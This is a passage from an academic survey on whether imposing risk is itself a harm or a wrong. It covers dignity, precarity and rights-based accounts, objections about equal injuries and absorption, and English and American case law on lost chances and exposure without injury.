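Placani's account concerns how the person who imposes the risk treats the victim. She considers only risks that someone intentionally imposes on a person who hasn't consented, and she concentrates on cases where the imposer raises the chance of harm in order to bring the harm about. She contrasts these with the case of Martin, who puts obstacles on the course of a drag race to make it more challenging and more fun. Martin means to increase the danger but would be devastated if anyone got hurt.

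Placani argues that acting in order to harm someone, without a justification, is wrong whether or not the harm follows. She argues that such an act also treats the victim as a target and so denies her equal moral standing. Placani thinks people have an interest in this standing, which she calls dignity, and she follows Feinberg in counting a setback to an interest as a harm. In one of her examples, a daughter takes aim at her mother from a distance, meaning to kill her, but a car gets in the way and stops her. Placani thinks the mother is already worse off, because her daughter has made her a target.

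This gives Placani a reply to Perry. Perry thinks that a risk sets back only secondary interests, but he counts dignity among the core interests, alongside life and health. If targeting someone sets back her dignity directly, his distinction doesn't rule out risk-harm. Placani's account also handles the coma case better than Oberdiek's, because a person can be a target without being able to choose anything.

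However, Placani has to treat dignity as something people can lose. Many people think of it as a worth that nobody can take away, and an interest in such a worth could never be set back. She therefore understands dignity as relational, meaning it depends on how people treat each other. A sceptic might still ask what the mother has lost if neither she nor anyone else ever learns what her daughter nearly did.

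Bowen objects that disrespect can't explain why the risk matters morally. He thinks subjecting Target to the risk is disrespectful because Shooter has a duty to her not to do it. Placani could accept this, because she argues for the wrong first, from the attacker's intention, and uses dignity only to show that the wrong is also a harm. She says that nobody can violate another person's dignity without acting wrongly. Her conclusion survives, but this kind of harm is less useful for justifying a ban, since a legislator who wanted to ban Roulette because it harms Target would first have to show that it wrongs her.

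Bowen's other objections are that Placani's account treats similar cases differently for no apparent reason. A falling tree harms a walker whether or not somebody pushed it, but on this account the danger of a falling tree can harm him only if a person put him in that danger. Similarly, injuring someone for a good reason still harms him, but on this account exposing him to a risk for a good reason does not. If an ambulance rushes past a pedestrian on the way to an emergency, the driver shows him no disrespect, so he suffers no risk-harm, although a malicious driver might have put him in the same danger.

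Placani can reply that a harm of disrespect would naturally behave like this, since only a person can insult you. But the harm then seems to come from the insult, not the risk. Suppose someone secretly empties a revolver, and an attacker who thinks it is loaded aims it at a sleeper's head and pulls the trigger. The attacker shows the sleeper as much disrespect as if the gun were loaded. Placani requires the attacker to have actually raised the chance of harm, but it is hard to see why an interest in dignity would need this.

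Bnefsi raises a problem about the size of risks. Irina and Emma both poison Rosaria out of revenge. Irina's poison has a 50 per cent chance of killing her. Emma's can work only if Irina's does, and even then it has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing the death. Bnefsi argues that, on the dignity account, the two risks harm Rosaria equally because both women want her dead. Placani can partly answer this, because she counts only non-trivial increases in danger, and the increase from Emma's poison may be too small. She could also say that larger risks are more disrespectful, which Bowen finds plausible, but she would then have to explain why they are when the intention is the same.

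### Infliction of precarity

The most recent version of these ideas is Al-Obaidi's *Infliction of Precarity* (2026), which argues that the law should treat some unjustified risks as torts whether or not the risked outcome occurs. The injury would be a threat to a dignity interest in "the integrity of our capabilities and opportunities", which Al-Obaidi explains as an interest in securing one's life from persistent and escalated vulnerability. Al-Obaidi reasons that a person's wellbeing plausibly depends as much on what she is able to do and become as on what she achieves. The proposal shares Placani's language of dignity, but its focus on the victim's lasting condition brings it closer to Lazar's concern with security.

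Courts in the United States mostly reject such claims, as Bnefsi shows in an earlier proposal under the same name. In Berry v. City of Chicago, residents sued over lead in their drinking water, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that an increased risk is not an injury in itself. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a risk of harm was not enough to give people standing to sue in federal court. Some courts award damages for the cost of medical monitoring after an exposure or for the fear of a future disease, but these awards cover an expense or distress rather than the risk itself. In the rare cases where courts have compensated people for an increased risk of disease, they based the award on the anticipated illness and reduced it to reflect the chance that the illness never comes. Under the new tort, a court would instead compensate the victim for being left vulnerable.

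Bnefsi applies the idea to the train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, which released vinyl chloride and other chemicals. The outcome harms included symptoms such as headaches and coughing, which many residents reported, and chemical bronchitis, which doctors diagnosed in some. In Bnefsi's view, the railway company, Norfolk Southern, arguably also injured the exposed residents by leaving them with a lasting danger to their health, whether or not they ever become ill.

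Bnefsi explains why vulnerability is bad in itself by comparing it with wasted potential. The philosopher Michal Masny discusses Sophie Germain, an early nineteenth-century French mathematician whom the leading institutions shut out because she was a woman. Her life was good but also in some way tragic, because of what she could have achieved. Bnefsi reasons that if good things that could have happened affect how well a life goes, then so do bad things that could have happened.

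The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Germain would probably have achieved more if people had treated her fairly, which makes her loss more like an outcome harm than a pure risk. A closer parallel to a risk that never leads to harm is an opportunity that never leads to a benefit, such as Dan's chance to ski, and it is far from obvious that this chance did him any good. Bnefsi also locates the harm in a reduced capacity to secure oneself against danger. A baby has almost no such capacity, so Bowen's objection about infants seems to apply too.

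### Which cases each account covers

The table applies the four accounts to six cases in which nobody is injured. "Open" marks a case that the account's defender leaves unsettled.

| Case | Autonomy (Oberdiek) | Security (Lazar) | Dignity (Placani) | Precarity (Al-Obaidi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden trap on a path that the walker often uses | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the trapper means to hurt someone | Only if the danger persists |
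| A gunman fires at a waking adult and misses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the danger is brief |
| Shooter plays roulette on the sleeping Target | Doubtful | Yes | Open, since she plays for fun | No, she plays once |
| Shooter plays roulette on a baby | No | Yes for luck, no for control | Open | No, she plays once |
| A surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient | Doubtful | Yes | Open, since it was an accident | Probably |
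| A tree that nobody neglected nearly falls on a walker | Perhaps, if it makes the path unsafe | No | No | No |

Roulette is a harder case for Placani than it first appears, because Shooter wants the thrill of the gamble, not Target's death. That makes Shooter more like Martin than like a murderer who misses. Placani says that reckless and negligent risks can also set back dignity, but doesn't say which ones do.

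Lazar's account covers the most cases, including Roulette, but only if security is good for people in itself. Lazar's account and the dignity and precarity accounts all leave out the tree case, because they require somebody to be responsible for the danger. The autonomy account might include it, since a path can become unsafe without anyone causing it. But the autonomy account leaves out the baby case, and it can include Target only by treating safe sleep as an option that Shooter took from her.

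## The view that only bad outcomes are harms

People who think that only bad outcomes are harms think that nobody in the table's six cases was harmed. The bullet missed, the tree fell clear of the walker, and both sleepers woke up as usual. This outcome-only view doesn't imply that Shooter behaved well. Its defenders think that risks matter because of the injuries they can lead to, but that a person loses nothing when a risk she faced leads to none.

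They can also accept that being at risk often causes harm. Maheshwari contrasts the "Constitutive Claim", on which the risk is itself a loss of wellbeing, with the "Contingent Claim", on which a risk is harmful because of its consequences, such as distress. She argues that the Constitutive Claim fails whether its defender appeals to preferences or autonomy. She accepts the Contingent Claim, but only for a narrow range of cases, so she doesn't think harm explains in general what is wrong with imposing pure risks.

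If Shooter confessed, the distress and expense Target would suffer would be outcome harms like any others. They would depend on what she believes, not on the danger she was in. If Shooter had made the story up, she would lie awake just as long and pay just as much for a new lock. Other people's beliefs can also cause harm. An employer who learns that an applicant has a high risk of heart disease might reject her. Even if her heart never fails and she never hears of the risk, she has still lost the job. On the outcome-only view, the lost job is the harm and the risk is only its cause.

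Ordinary speech gives the view some support. Bowen points out that we talk about a risk of harm, not a risk of *more* harm, as we might if we thought the risk was already harming someone. He admits this is probably not decisive.

### The charge of circularity

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd has argued that views of this kind are confused from the start. In a 1996 article that Placani quotes, she rejected the idea that risking a wrong is itself a wrong. To risk is to risk a wrong, she wrote, so "what is wrong cannot therefore be to risk". Placani thinks the same objection applies to harm. Suppose that harm includes risks of harm, and that Shooter put Target at risk of harm. Then Shooter also put Target at risk of being at risk, which would be a further harm, and the risk of that would be another, and so on, without the definition ever identifying anything that could be bad for Target.

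Placani replies that "harm" refers here both to the harm of the action, which she calls H1, and to the harmful outcome, H2, which may or may not follow. Someone who risks H2 inflicts H1, and this is not circular because H1 and H2 are different kinds of harm. She also calls H1 a "seed-harm", from which the worse harm may grow.

This answers the charge only if we can say what H1 is without mentioning risk of harm again. Finkelstein tries to do this by appealing to a frustrated preference, Oberdiek appeals to lost autonomy, and Placani's own account appeals to an insult to dignity. If these attempts fail, "H1" is just a label for having been at risk, and the sceptic can ask again why that was bad for anyone. So Hurd's charge doesn't refute risk-harm, but it shows that defenders of risk-harm need one of these accounts, or a similar one, to succeed.

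Placani also objects that Stephen Perry argues in a circle. Perry says that only setbacks to core interests are harms, and he asks the reader to assume that a risk sets back no core interest. She points out that anyone who grants him both points has already agreed that risks are not harms. Perry also appeals to a strong intuition that someone who tries and fails to injure him has not harmed him. Her objection does not address that intuition.

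### Two victims with the same injury

Bowen's most general argument against risk-harm applies whatever the harm consists of. In his example, Threatener exposes Victim 1 to a 0.5 chance of electrocution and Victim 2 to a 0.25 chance. If risk is a harm, presumably a larger risk is a larger harm, so if both escape, Victim 1 has been harmed more. Anyone who believes in risk-harm should accept that. But suppose the current reaches both and injures them equally.

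Bowen illustrates the problem with a rule he calls crude, on which each risk-harm equals the probability of the injury times its severity. If the electrocution is a harm of 100, Victim 1 has suffered 50 for the risk and 100 for the injury, a total of 150. Victim 2 has suffered 25 and 100, a total of 125. Yet most people would say that Threatener harmed them equally. Bowen calls this the Magnitude of Harm Problem.

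He thinks it looks worse when nobody is to blame. If lightning strikes two walkers, it is hard to believe that it harmed one of them more because she had been more likely to be struck. People also usually think compensation should be proportionate to harm, so Victim 1 could demand more money than Victim 2 for identical burns. A larger risk could also make up for a smaller injury. Under the same rule, a person who suffers a harm of 100 after a 0.2 risk and a person who suffers a harm of 80 after a 0.5 risk both have a total harm of 120, so they count as equally harmed.

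A defender might say that when we call the two victims equally harmed, we are thinking only of the electrocution. Bowen answers that even when we ask whether Victim 1 is worse off all things considered, the answer still seems to be no.

A better reply is that his numbers are too big. If the risk-harms were 2 and 1 instead of 50 and 25, the totals would be 102 and 101, and few people have intuitions precise enough to rule out so small a difference. But a harm of 2 is far too small to explain why Shooter's game was so serious, and a larger one makes the difference between the totals stranger. A defender could make the harm the same size for every risk, which would give the victims equal totals, but then a one in a million chance of death would harm someone as much as a one in six chance.

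### Absorption

Finkelstein had already proposed a solution. On her view, being at risk harms even a person who escapes injury, but if the injury happens, the loss it brings absorbs that harm, leaving only the injury. Placani adopts the same idea, comparing the injury to a plant that includes the seed it grew from.

Absorption also solves a second problem, which both writers discuss. Suppose someone pushes a brick off a roof above a pedestrian. The chance that it will break his shoulder is 30 per cent as it leaves the roof, 60 per cent halfway down and 90 per cent just above him. If these risks count as harms of 30, 60 and 90, and the broken shoulder as a harm of 100, the total is 280. We could make the total as large as we liked by counting more moments. With absorption, the pedestrian suffers a harm of 100, however many moments we count.

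The table shows what absorption does to Bowen's two victims.

| | Victim 1 (risk 0.5) | Victim 2 (risk 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if she escapes | 50 | 25 |
| Harm if she is electrocuted, adding the two harms | 150 | 125 |
| Harm if she is electrocuted, with absorption | 100 | 100 |
| What the electrocution adds, with absorption | 50 | 75 |

The totals now match, but Bowen objects to the bottom row. He argues that the harm of an outcome is the difference between how a person fares if it happens and how she fares if it doesn't. On that measure, the same electrocution harms Victim 1 by 50 and Victim 2 by 75, merely because their chances of escaping differed.

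Finkelstein's defender could reply that an injury often does less harm to someone who is already badly off, as a second bullet does less harm to a man dying of the first. She could add that Threatener's conduct as a whole still leaves both victims 100 worse off than if he had stayed away. That is reasonable as a claim about Threatener, but the bottom row is still a problem for rescues. If a rescuer arrives when the current is about to reach both women and can free only one, these figures imply that she would spare Victim 1 a harm of 50 or Victim 2 a harm of 75. She would then have more reason to save Victim 2, who had been in less danger. Hardly anyone would accept this, and any planner that scored its actions this way would have the same bias.

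Bowen also objects that nothing explains why the risk-harm should disappear when the injury occurs. He considers a comparison with pre-emption, as when Ann shoots Beth but someone else would have shot her if Ann hadn't. Ann seems to harm Beth even though Beth would have been no better off without her. Similarly, the risk-harm might forestall part of the harm that the injury would have done. Bowen doubts that there is a good reason for this.

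If risk harms people by frustrating their desire to be safe, a defender could say that this desire no longer matters once they are injured, because they wanted safety only to avoid injury. But that makes the desire derivative, and on Bowen's view frustrating a derivative desire does a person no harm. If people want safety for its own sake, it is unclear why an injury should cancel the loss.

The appeal to dignity has the same problem. A greater risk is plausibly a greater insult, and Placani holds that the insult is complete before anyone is hurt. So Victim 1 has suffered the worse insult and the same burns, and the two victims' total harms are again unequal. This holds even if, as Placani might say, there is a single insult whether or not the injury follows.

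Another defence of absorption is that when an injury happens, its probability turns out to have been 1, so both victims ran the same risk. Bowen answers that by the same reasoning the probability turns out to have been 0 whenever no injury happens. There would then be no risk-harm in Roulette, the case the theory was meant to explain.

These arguments count strongly against the view that risk-harm adds to a person's other losses. They depend on an intuition about equal injuries, but Finkelstein and Placani share that intuition, which is why they needed absorption.

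### Lost chances in English courts

Judges have had to take a position on these questions, because in English law a negligence claim fails unless the claimant has suffered damage. In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, Lord Nicholls explained how judges usually handle probability. They decide past events on the balance of probabilities, and treat anything more likely than not as certain. They treat future events as chances. If a worker sues over an injured hand, the court first decides whether the accident damaged it, then estimates how likely the hand is to develop arthritis. If the chance is 30 per cent, he receives 30 per cent of the compensation for arthritis, whether or not he ever gets it. The court is paying for a risk, but only as part of measuring the damage to his hand, and without that injury he would have no claim.

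The House of Lords applied the rule about past events in Hotson v East Berkshire Health Authority in 1987. A thirteen-year-old boy hurt his hip falling from a tree, and the hospital negligently took five days to diagnose the injury. McGregor (2009), in *McGregor on Damages*, puts the risk that he would have become disabled even with prompt treatment at 75 per cent, and the delay made it inevitable. According to CaseMine's *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority*, the trial judge valued the disability at £46,000 and awarded a quarter of that, £11,500, for the lost chance, plus £150 for five days of pain. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the Lords overturned the £11,500 award. The boy would probably have become disabled anyway, so in law the fall had caused his disability and the delay had not. The Lords left open whether a court could ever award damages for a lost chance in a personal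 injury case.

The same question arose in Gregg. Malcolm Gregg went to his doctor with a lump under his arm, and Dr Scott negligently told him that it was harmless. It was cancer, and treatment began nine months late, after the disease had spread. His chance of surviving ten years without the disease had been 42 per cent, and by the time of the trial it was 25 per cent. The law firm CMS describes this as a loss of 17 per cent, meaning that his risk of not surviving ten years without the disease rose by 17 percentage points. Because his chance had been below half before the delay, he could not show that the delay had probably changed the outcome. The Independent reported that the Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two, with Lord Nicholls and Lord Hope dissenting.

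Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, reasoned that the law treats everything as having a definite cause, even if nobody knows what it is. This resembles Stephen Perry's argument that if earlier events fix what happens next, a patient like Gregg either was going to recover or was not. Lord Hoffmann also thought that replacing probable causation with possible causation would be so great a change that it would amount to "a legislative act", as quoted in Insurance Times, and that Parliament should decide on it because it would affect insurers and the National Health Service. Baroness Hale noted that the change could also leave some claimants worse off, because a patient whose injury the doctor probably caused now receives full damages and would receive less under a proportional rule.

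Lord Nicholls thought this left the doctor's duty empty in many cases. A patient who loses a 55 per cent chance of recovery gets full compensation, while one who loses a 45 per cent chance gets nothing, although the doctor has failed both and both have lost something valuable. English courts had compensated other lost chances for decades. In 1911 a woman won damages from the organisers of a beauty competition for depriving her of the chance to win it, and in 1958 a client won damages from solicitors who had missed the deadline for a lawsuit. In such cases, he said, the law treats the lost chance "as itself actionable damage", and the claimant has to prove only that she probably lost it. Lord Nicholls wanted the same rule for patients.

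These cases may not support risk-harm as much as they appear to, because Lord Nicholls had to answer a statistical argument that shows how different they are from Roulette. Take a hundred patients like Gregg. With prompt treatment 42 of them survive, and with late treatment 25 do. If the delay never saves anyone, 17 patients die because of it and the outcome for the other 83 is the same. Paying each patient 17 per cent of a full award gives the 17 much too little and pays the 83 for nothing. Lord Nicholls called the logic of this objection "impeccable", but he thought that fairness required courts to use the statistics anyway, because nobody can ever know which group a patient belonged to.

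A person who thinks that only outcomes are harms can accept Lord Nicholls's rule, because the award compensates for an outcome harm that may have happened but that nobody can prove. In Roulette, we know that the chamber was empty, so there was no outcome harm. An award to Target would have to be for the chance itself, and Lord Nicholls's reasons for helping Gregg do not obviously apply to her.

The Lords came closer to calling a risk a harm in Barker v Corus in 2006. Barker had died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after breathing in the dust while working for two employers and, for short periods, for himself. No one could show which exposure had caused the disease. In 2002, in Fairchild v Glenhaven, the Lords had relaxed the usual rules so that a victim in this position could sue any employer who had wrongly increased the risk. The trial judge in Barker had ordered Corus to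 pay full damages, less 20 per cent for Barker's own carelessness. The Lords held each employer liable only for its share of the total risk, so a company responsible for a fifth of the risk would pay a fifth of the damages.

Lord Hoffmann said that the damage in such a case was the creation of the risk, but that only someone who had developed the disease could claim for it. A healthy worker with the same exposure would therefore receive nothing, which is hard to explain if the risk itself was the harm.

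Parliament reversed the result for mesothelioma within months. The Compensation Act 2006 made every responsible employer liable for all the damage, which protects families when one of the companies no longer exists, and left the employers to divide the cost among themselves. In 2012 the UK Supreme Court, in a dispute over employers' insurance, rejected the idea that the risk alone was the injury, reasoning that otherwise anyone who had breathed in the dust could sue.

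### Exposed but healthy claimants in America

Many American courts do allow patients to sue for a lost chance. In their account of the doctrine, Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, explain that courts multiply the reduction in the patient's chance by the damages that the full injury would bring. Applied to Hotson, this formula gives exactly the £11,500 that the Lords took away. (The second author is Ronen Perry, a different scholar from Stephen Perry.)

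Lawyers disagree about what the formula measures. Some think the courts have recognised the lost chance itself as a new kind of harm. Others think the courts have relaxed the rules about causation, so that the doctor pays for the actual injury in proportion to the probability that she caused it. The history favours the second view, because courts created the doctrine for patients who had already suffered an injury but could not prove its cause.

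Adar and Perry find that courts have not accepted the broader theory that any wrongful increase in risk is a harm that deserves compensation. In Lowe v. Philip Morris in 2008, a smoker sued a tobacco company because years of smoking had raised her risk of lung cancer. The Supreme Court of Oregon held that the threat of a future illness was not enough for a negligence claim, and it did not make the company pay for tests that might detect the disease early.

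Some states do allow claims for the cost of such tests, which lawyers call medical monitoring. In 1987, the Supreme Court of New Jersey allowed them for residents of Jackson Township, whose drinking water contained chemicals from a landfill, but it refused to compensate the residents for distress or for an increased risk that nobody could quantify. In 1993, California's highest court also allowed the cost of monitoring in some circumstances. In these cases, the courts compensate the expense that the risk justifies.

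Michael Buckley was a railway pipe fitter whose employer negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. He had no symptoms, but he sued over his fear of cancer and the cost of check-ups. In 1997 the US Supreme Court turned down both claims.

States still disagree about medical monitoring. Vermont passed a law in 2022 that lets people exposed to toxic substances sue for it. In 2023, the highest courts of New Hampshire and Delaware held that an increased risk of disease, without any present injury, was not enough for such a claim.

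Lawsuits in which product buyers say that a defect in other units has lowered the value of their own have also mostly failed. Scheuerman (2012), in *Against Liability for Private Risk Exposure*, describes one example, the lawsuits over Toyota cars that were prone to accelerate suddenly. Many of the owners who sued had never had the problem and did not claim any distress.

TransUnion v. Ramirez comes closest to a case of pure risk. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. During the seven months the case covered, it sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the US Supreme Court held that these people had suffered a real harm. The files on the other 6,332 stayed inside the company, and the lawyers had not shown that these people even knew they had been marked. The court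 held that the risk of their files being sent out was not enough to let them sue for damages in federal court.

The group's lawyers argued that its members had at least been at risk. Nobody gave the court a probability, but about 23 per cent of the people with a false alert had it passed on in those months, so the chance for someone with an alert on file at the start was perhaps about one in four. The court held, by five votes to four, that being at risk was not a harm that could support damages, though a serious and imminent risk may entitle someone to a court order to prevent the harm. The majority compared the group to a woman who drives home just ahead of a dangerous driver and arrives safely, which it said would ordinarily be cause for celebration and not for a lawsuit.

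This ruling concerned who may sue in federal courts, and judges have practical reasons for refusing claims by healthy people, including the number of such claims. These decisions therefore don't prove that risk is harmless, but they suggest that the outcome-only view is workable, since courts on both sides of the Atlantic constantly use probabilities while usually requiring that some injury, expense or distress has already happened.

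### Negligence without harm

Adar and Perry think the courts have made a different mistake. They strongly doubt that a risk could in itself make a person worse off, but they want the law to let people sue for unreasonable risks anyway. They propose dropping the requirement of harm from negligence.

Adar and Perry argue partly from consistency. Negligence law gives each of us a duty not to expose certain other people to foreseeable and unreasonable risks, and gives those people a matching right. A driver who speeds through a crossing breaks that duty at once, whether or not she hits anyone, yet the law offers the pedestrian nothing unless she hits him. Adar and Perry argue that a court which denies him a claim is in effect denying that the driver broke any duty to him. Hurd appears to side with them here. Writing with Michael Moore in 2002, she argued that the wrong of negligence lies in risking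 harm, not in causing it. This avoids the circularity she had complained of, because it separates the wrong from the harm.

They also argue that the present rule is unfair to the person at risk, who can only hope for the best, and inefficient, because it gives no one a reason to be careful until an injury occurs. Under their rule, Buckley could have asked a court to stop the exposure while he was still working in the dust. He might also have received a token sum to mark the violation of his right, the money the railway saved by not protecting him, or damages based on the size of the risk.

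Damages for risk could undercompensate people who are injured or make defendants pay more than the expected harm. Suppose an employer exposes a hundred workers to a 10 per cent risk of an illness for which damages are £100,000, and ten of them fall ill. Under the present rule, the ten receive £100,000 each, or £1 million in total. Paying all hundred workers £10,000 each for the risk costs the same, but leaves the sick with a tenth of what they need. If the court then tops up the ten to £100,000, as absorption would suggest, the employer pays £1.9 million for an expected harm of £1 million. Adar and Perry consider the objection that liability would be excessive and think their proposal survives it. A court that compensated both risks and injuries would still have to choose between these totals.

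An order to stop the exposure avoids the problem, because it involves no sum of money. A judge who granted Buckley one would protect his right to a reasonable level of safety without having to find that the dust had made his life worse.

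## The view that risking wrongs people without harming them

A court could protect Buckley without finding that he had lost anything, and the same reasoning applies to Shooter's game. We can agree that Target woke up no worse off and still think that Shooter violated a duty to Target, and that Target is therefore the one entitled to complain.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes three signs that a game like Shooter's infringes its victim's right. No amount of fun for anyone could justify it. The victim or a bystander could use even extreme force to prevent it. The state could punish the player unless she had a strong reason or excuse. All three signs are present whether or not the gun fires. Parr and Slavny (2019) write in *What's Wrong with Risk?* that people who impose risks do wrong "when they cast the dice, not just when they turn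 up snake eyes". Placani agrees that such games wrong people but argues that they also harm their victims' dignity, which the view in this section does not claim.

Denying that risking itself harms people avoids some of the difficulties that defenders of risk-harm face. If Threatener electrocutes two women after exposing one of them to twice the risk, we can say that both suffered equal harm but that Threatener wronged the one at greater risk more seriously. Bowen points out that his argument about equal injuries leaves room for this, since it concerns only harm. We also don't need to find something that a sleeping baby lost while Shooter aimed at her. She can have a right that nobody gamble with her life, because she would lose so much if the gamble went badly.

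Stephen Perry bases a right not to be put at risk on a secondary interest in safety, though he denies that a setback to this interest is a harm. As Steigleder (2012) explains in *Risk and Rights*, Perry thinks that a risk has no concrete effect on any particular person. If 25 per cent of the men who breathe a certain toxin at work will fall ill, that is a fact about the group, and each man either has the characteristics that make him vulnerable or does not. But Perry also thinks that rights protect important interests by giving other people duties to respect them. On his view, the interest in staying alive is so important that the secondary interest in safety can support a right too.

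### A right against every risk

McCarthy (1997) gives the simplest version of the right in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*. He argues that each of us has a right that other people not impose any risk of harm on us, however small, and calls this the Risk Thesis.

Smith illustrates the difficulty with a man who uses his toaster. There is some chance, perhaps one in billions, that he will start a fire that kills his neighbour. On the Risk Thesis, he infringes the neighbour's right, and the rights of everyone else the fire might reach. The same goes for driving to work or lighting a gas stove. If nobody may ever infringe a right, almost everything people do is forbidden. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

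McCarthy replies that rights are not absolute. Suppose I need a small amount of a drug to save my life, and you have plenty at home but are away on holiday. I may take what I need, but I must compensate you afterwards. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the best explanation of this duty is that I infringed your property right, though I was permitted to. Some philosophers say that I infringed the right without violating it, because they use "violate" only for infringements that lack a sufficient justification.

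Following Thomson, McCarthy holds that infringing a right is permissible, roughly, if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. He measures the burden of a risk by its expected harm, so a 0.1 probability of a harm of 10 is as great a burden as a certain harm of 1. The smaller the burden, the less good it takes to justify the act. Hardly any good is needed to justify making toast, but speeding needs a much stronger justification, such as getting an injured person to hospital. In normal circumstances, nothing would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent.

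If every shot is fatal and death counts as a harm of 100, the burden of Shooter's game is 100 divided by six, or about 16.7. McCarthy means that Target was "prospectively worse off", or worse off before anyone knew what would happen, not that her life went worse by that amount. He thinks her position at that point is what matters in deciding what Shooter may do.

McCarthy even denies that we have a separate right not to be harmed. Someone who knowingly harms you also imposes a risk of that harm on you, with probability 1, so the right against risk already forbids it. If there were two rights, a person who was put at risk and then injured could demand compensation twice for the same injury. With only one right, McCarthy doesn't need Finkelstein's absorption to avoid counting the harm twice.

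### Toast and the value of rights

An obvious objection is that a neighbour's right can't matter much if wanting toast is enough to justify infringing it. McCarthy suspects that the idea that no infringement can be trivial is a remnant of the mistaken belief that rights are absolute. He also thinks people don't take small risks seriously enough, especially when an action imposes them on very many people.

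Smith answers that someone can reject absolute rights and agree about the drug, but still hold that mere pleasure never justifies infringing a right. Toast brings only a small pleasure, so on this more moderate view the Risk Thesis still implies that it is wrong.

McCarthy raises a harder case. Every Sunday he drives in the country for pleasure, which exposes Jones, who lives near the road, to a one in a million risk of death. Suppose he could get the same pleasure by playing roulette on Jones with one bullet in a gun with a million chambers. The burden on Jones and the benefit to McCarthy are the same in both cases, so if the drive is permissible the game should be too, yet many people think it is not. McCarthy suggests that they are responding to intentions, since the player intends to impose the risk and the driver only knows that he is imposing it.

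Smith tests this by changing the intentions. Suppose a man's toaster is broken, and someone offers to make him toast if he plays this kind of roulette on his neighbour. He only wants breakfast, but if he accepts, he behaves hardly better than if he had played for the thrill. Now suppose a malicious man switches on a working toaster solely to expose his neighbour to the tiny risk of a fire. Even so, if the neighbour broke his fingers to stop him, or even just smashed the toaster, we would quickly come to sympathise with the malicious man. So intentions don't seem to explain the difference between the two activities.

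The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that activities such as driving are permissible because they are valuable to society and a normal part of people's lives. Smith doubts this too, because making toast would not become anything like playing Russian roulette on strangers if very few people owned toasters, and Russian roulette on strangers would not become acceptable if it were an established custom.

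Another way to avoid paralysis is to define the right so that it permits some risks. Steigleder holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm "without sufficient reasons". He thinks each person also has a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk, because a general ban on some kinds of risk would restrict freedom too much.

In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta consider a similar solution for the law. They describe a hang-glider pilot who plans to land in a field where someone may be walking. We could say that the pilot endangers the walker, or that the walker endangers himself by crossing a field where people land. They suggest that we could treat people as imposing a risk only when somebody behaves carelessly, which would settle such questions in a way that fits negligence law. On this definition,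 a man who makes toast with ordinary care imposes no risk on anyone.

But we then need to know which risks it is careless to run, and the right was largely meant to settle that. McCarthy makes a similar complaint about the view that your right in the drug is only a right that nobody take it impermissibly. Such a right can't explain why an act is permissible. Steigleder's right can help explain this only if he can say what makes a reason sufficient without relying on our judgements about what people may do.

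### A right against high risks only

A more natural repair is to say that people have a right only against high risks, so that someone infringes your right if the probability that their action will harm you exceeds some threshold. The risk in Toast is well below any sensible threshold, and the one-in-six risk in Shooter is far above it. McCarthy objects that it is unclear where to draw the line, and anyone who sets numerical risk limits for a machine faces the same difficulty. But many useful rules have somewhat arbitrary limits. Smith shows that the repair fails for other reasons, wherever the line is drawn.

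For the sake of argument, he sets the threshold at one in 500,000. Suppose Shooter has 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, with one cartridge among them. She chooses a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at Target and pulls the trigger. The probability that she kills Target is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, so on the repaired view she infringes no right. Yet her enjoyment could not justify the game, and Smith thinks that bystanders could still use force to stop it and the state could still punish her. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because Shooter could always use more revolvers. With a billion of them, the probability would be one in six billion, which may be lower than the risk from the toaster.

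Smith's second test comes from McCarthy, who adapted it from the philosopher Dennis McKerlie. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond he shares with a neighbour, there is a one in a thousand chance that he will harm her. If he pours it into a river, each of the million people downstream faces a one in a million chance of harm. Only the neighbour's risk exceeds the threshold of one in 500,000, so on the repaired view he infringes her right by using the pond and nobody's by using the river. The view therefore implies that, other things being equal, he should use the river.

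The river, however, is far more likely than the pond to hurt someone. In the river case, each person has a 0.999999 chance of escaping harm. If the risks are independent, the chance that all million people escape is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 0.368. The chance that at least one person is hurt is therefore about 63.2 per cent (Smith gives 64 per cent), compared with 0.1 per cent in the pond case.

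This figure depends on the risks being independent. If the chemical would reach either everyone or no one, the chance that anybody is hurt would be only one in a million, but a million people would then be hurt. Whether or not the risks are independent, the expected number of injuries is one for the river and a thousandth for the pond, so the river is a thousand times worse in expected harm.

The original Risk Thesis gives a better answer here, because pouring the chemical into the river infringes a million rights and dumping it in the pond infringes one. McCarthy uses a version of the case with different numbers to argue that even the smallest risks count. He adds that people sometimes have to compensate someone they have injured by imposing a very small risk, which is hard to explain unless the risk infringed the victim's right.

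### Normic risk

Smith concludes that both versions are mistaken in assuming that how risky an action is depends on how probable the harm is. He proposes a second measure, normic risk, on which an outcome is riskier the less special explanation it would need if it happened.

In the game with 100,000 revolvers, the cartridge has to be in some chamber, and it would be no stranger for it to be under the hammer than anywhere else. Target's death would therefore need no special explanation. Smith compares this with a lottery, in which a particular sequence of winning numbers is very improbable but needs no more explanation than any other. But if the neighbour died because a man made toast, people would want to know whether the toaster was faulty, why the fire spread and why nobody raised the alarm.

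To make the measure more exact, Smith ranks possible situations by how normal they are, with rank 0 for the most normal, rank 1 for the next most normal, and so on. The abnormality of a harm, given an action, is the rank of the most normal situation in which the action causes the harm, minus the rank of the most normal situation in which someone performs the action. In Roulette, the gun fires in some of the most normal situations, so the abnormality of Target's death is 0 and her normic risk is as high as it can be. Adding more revolvers doesn't change that. If the toaster kills the neighbour only in situations of rank 7, the abnormality of his death is 7 and his normic risk is low.

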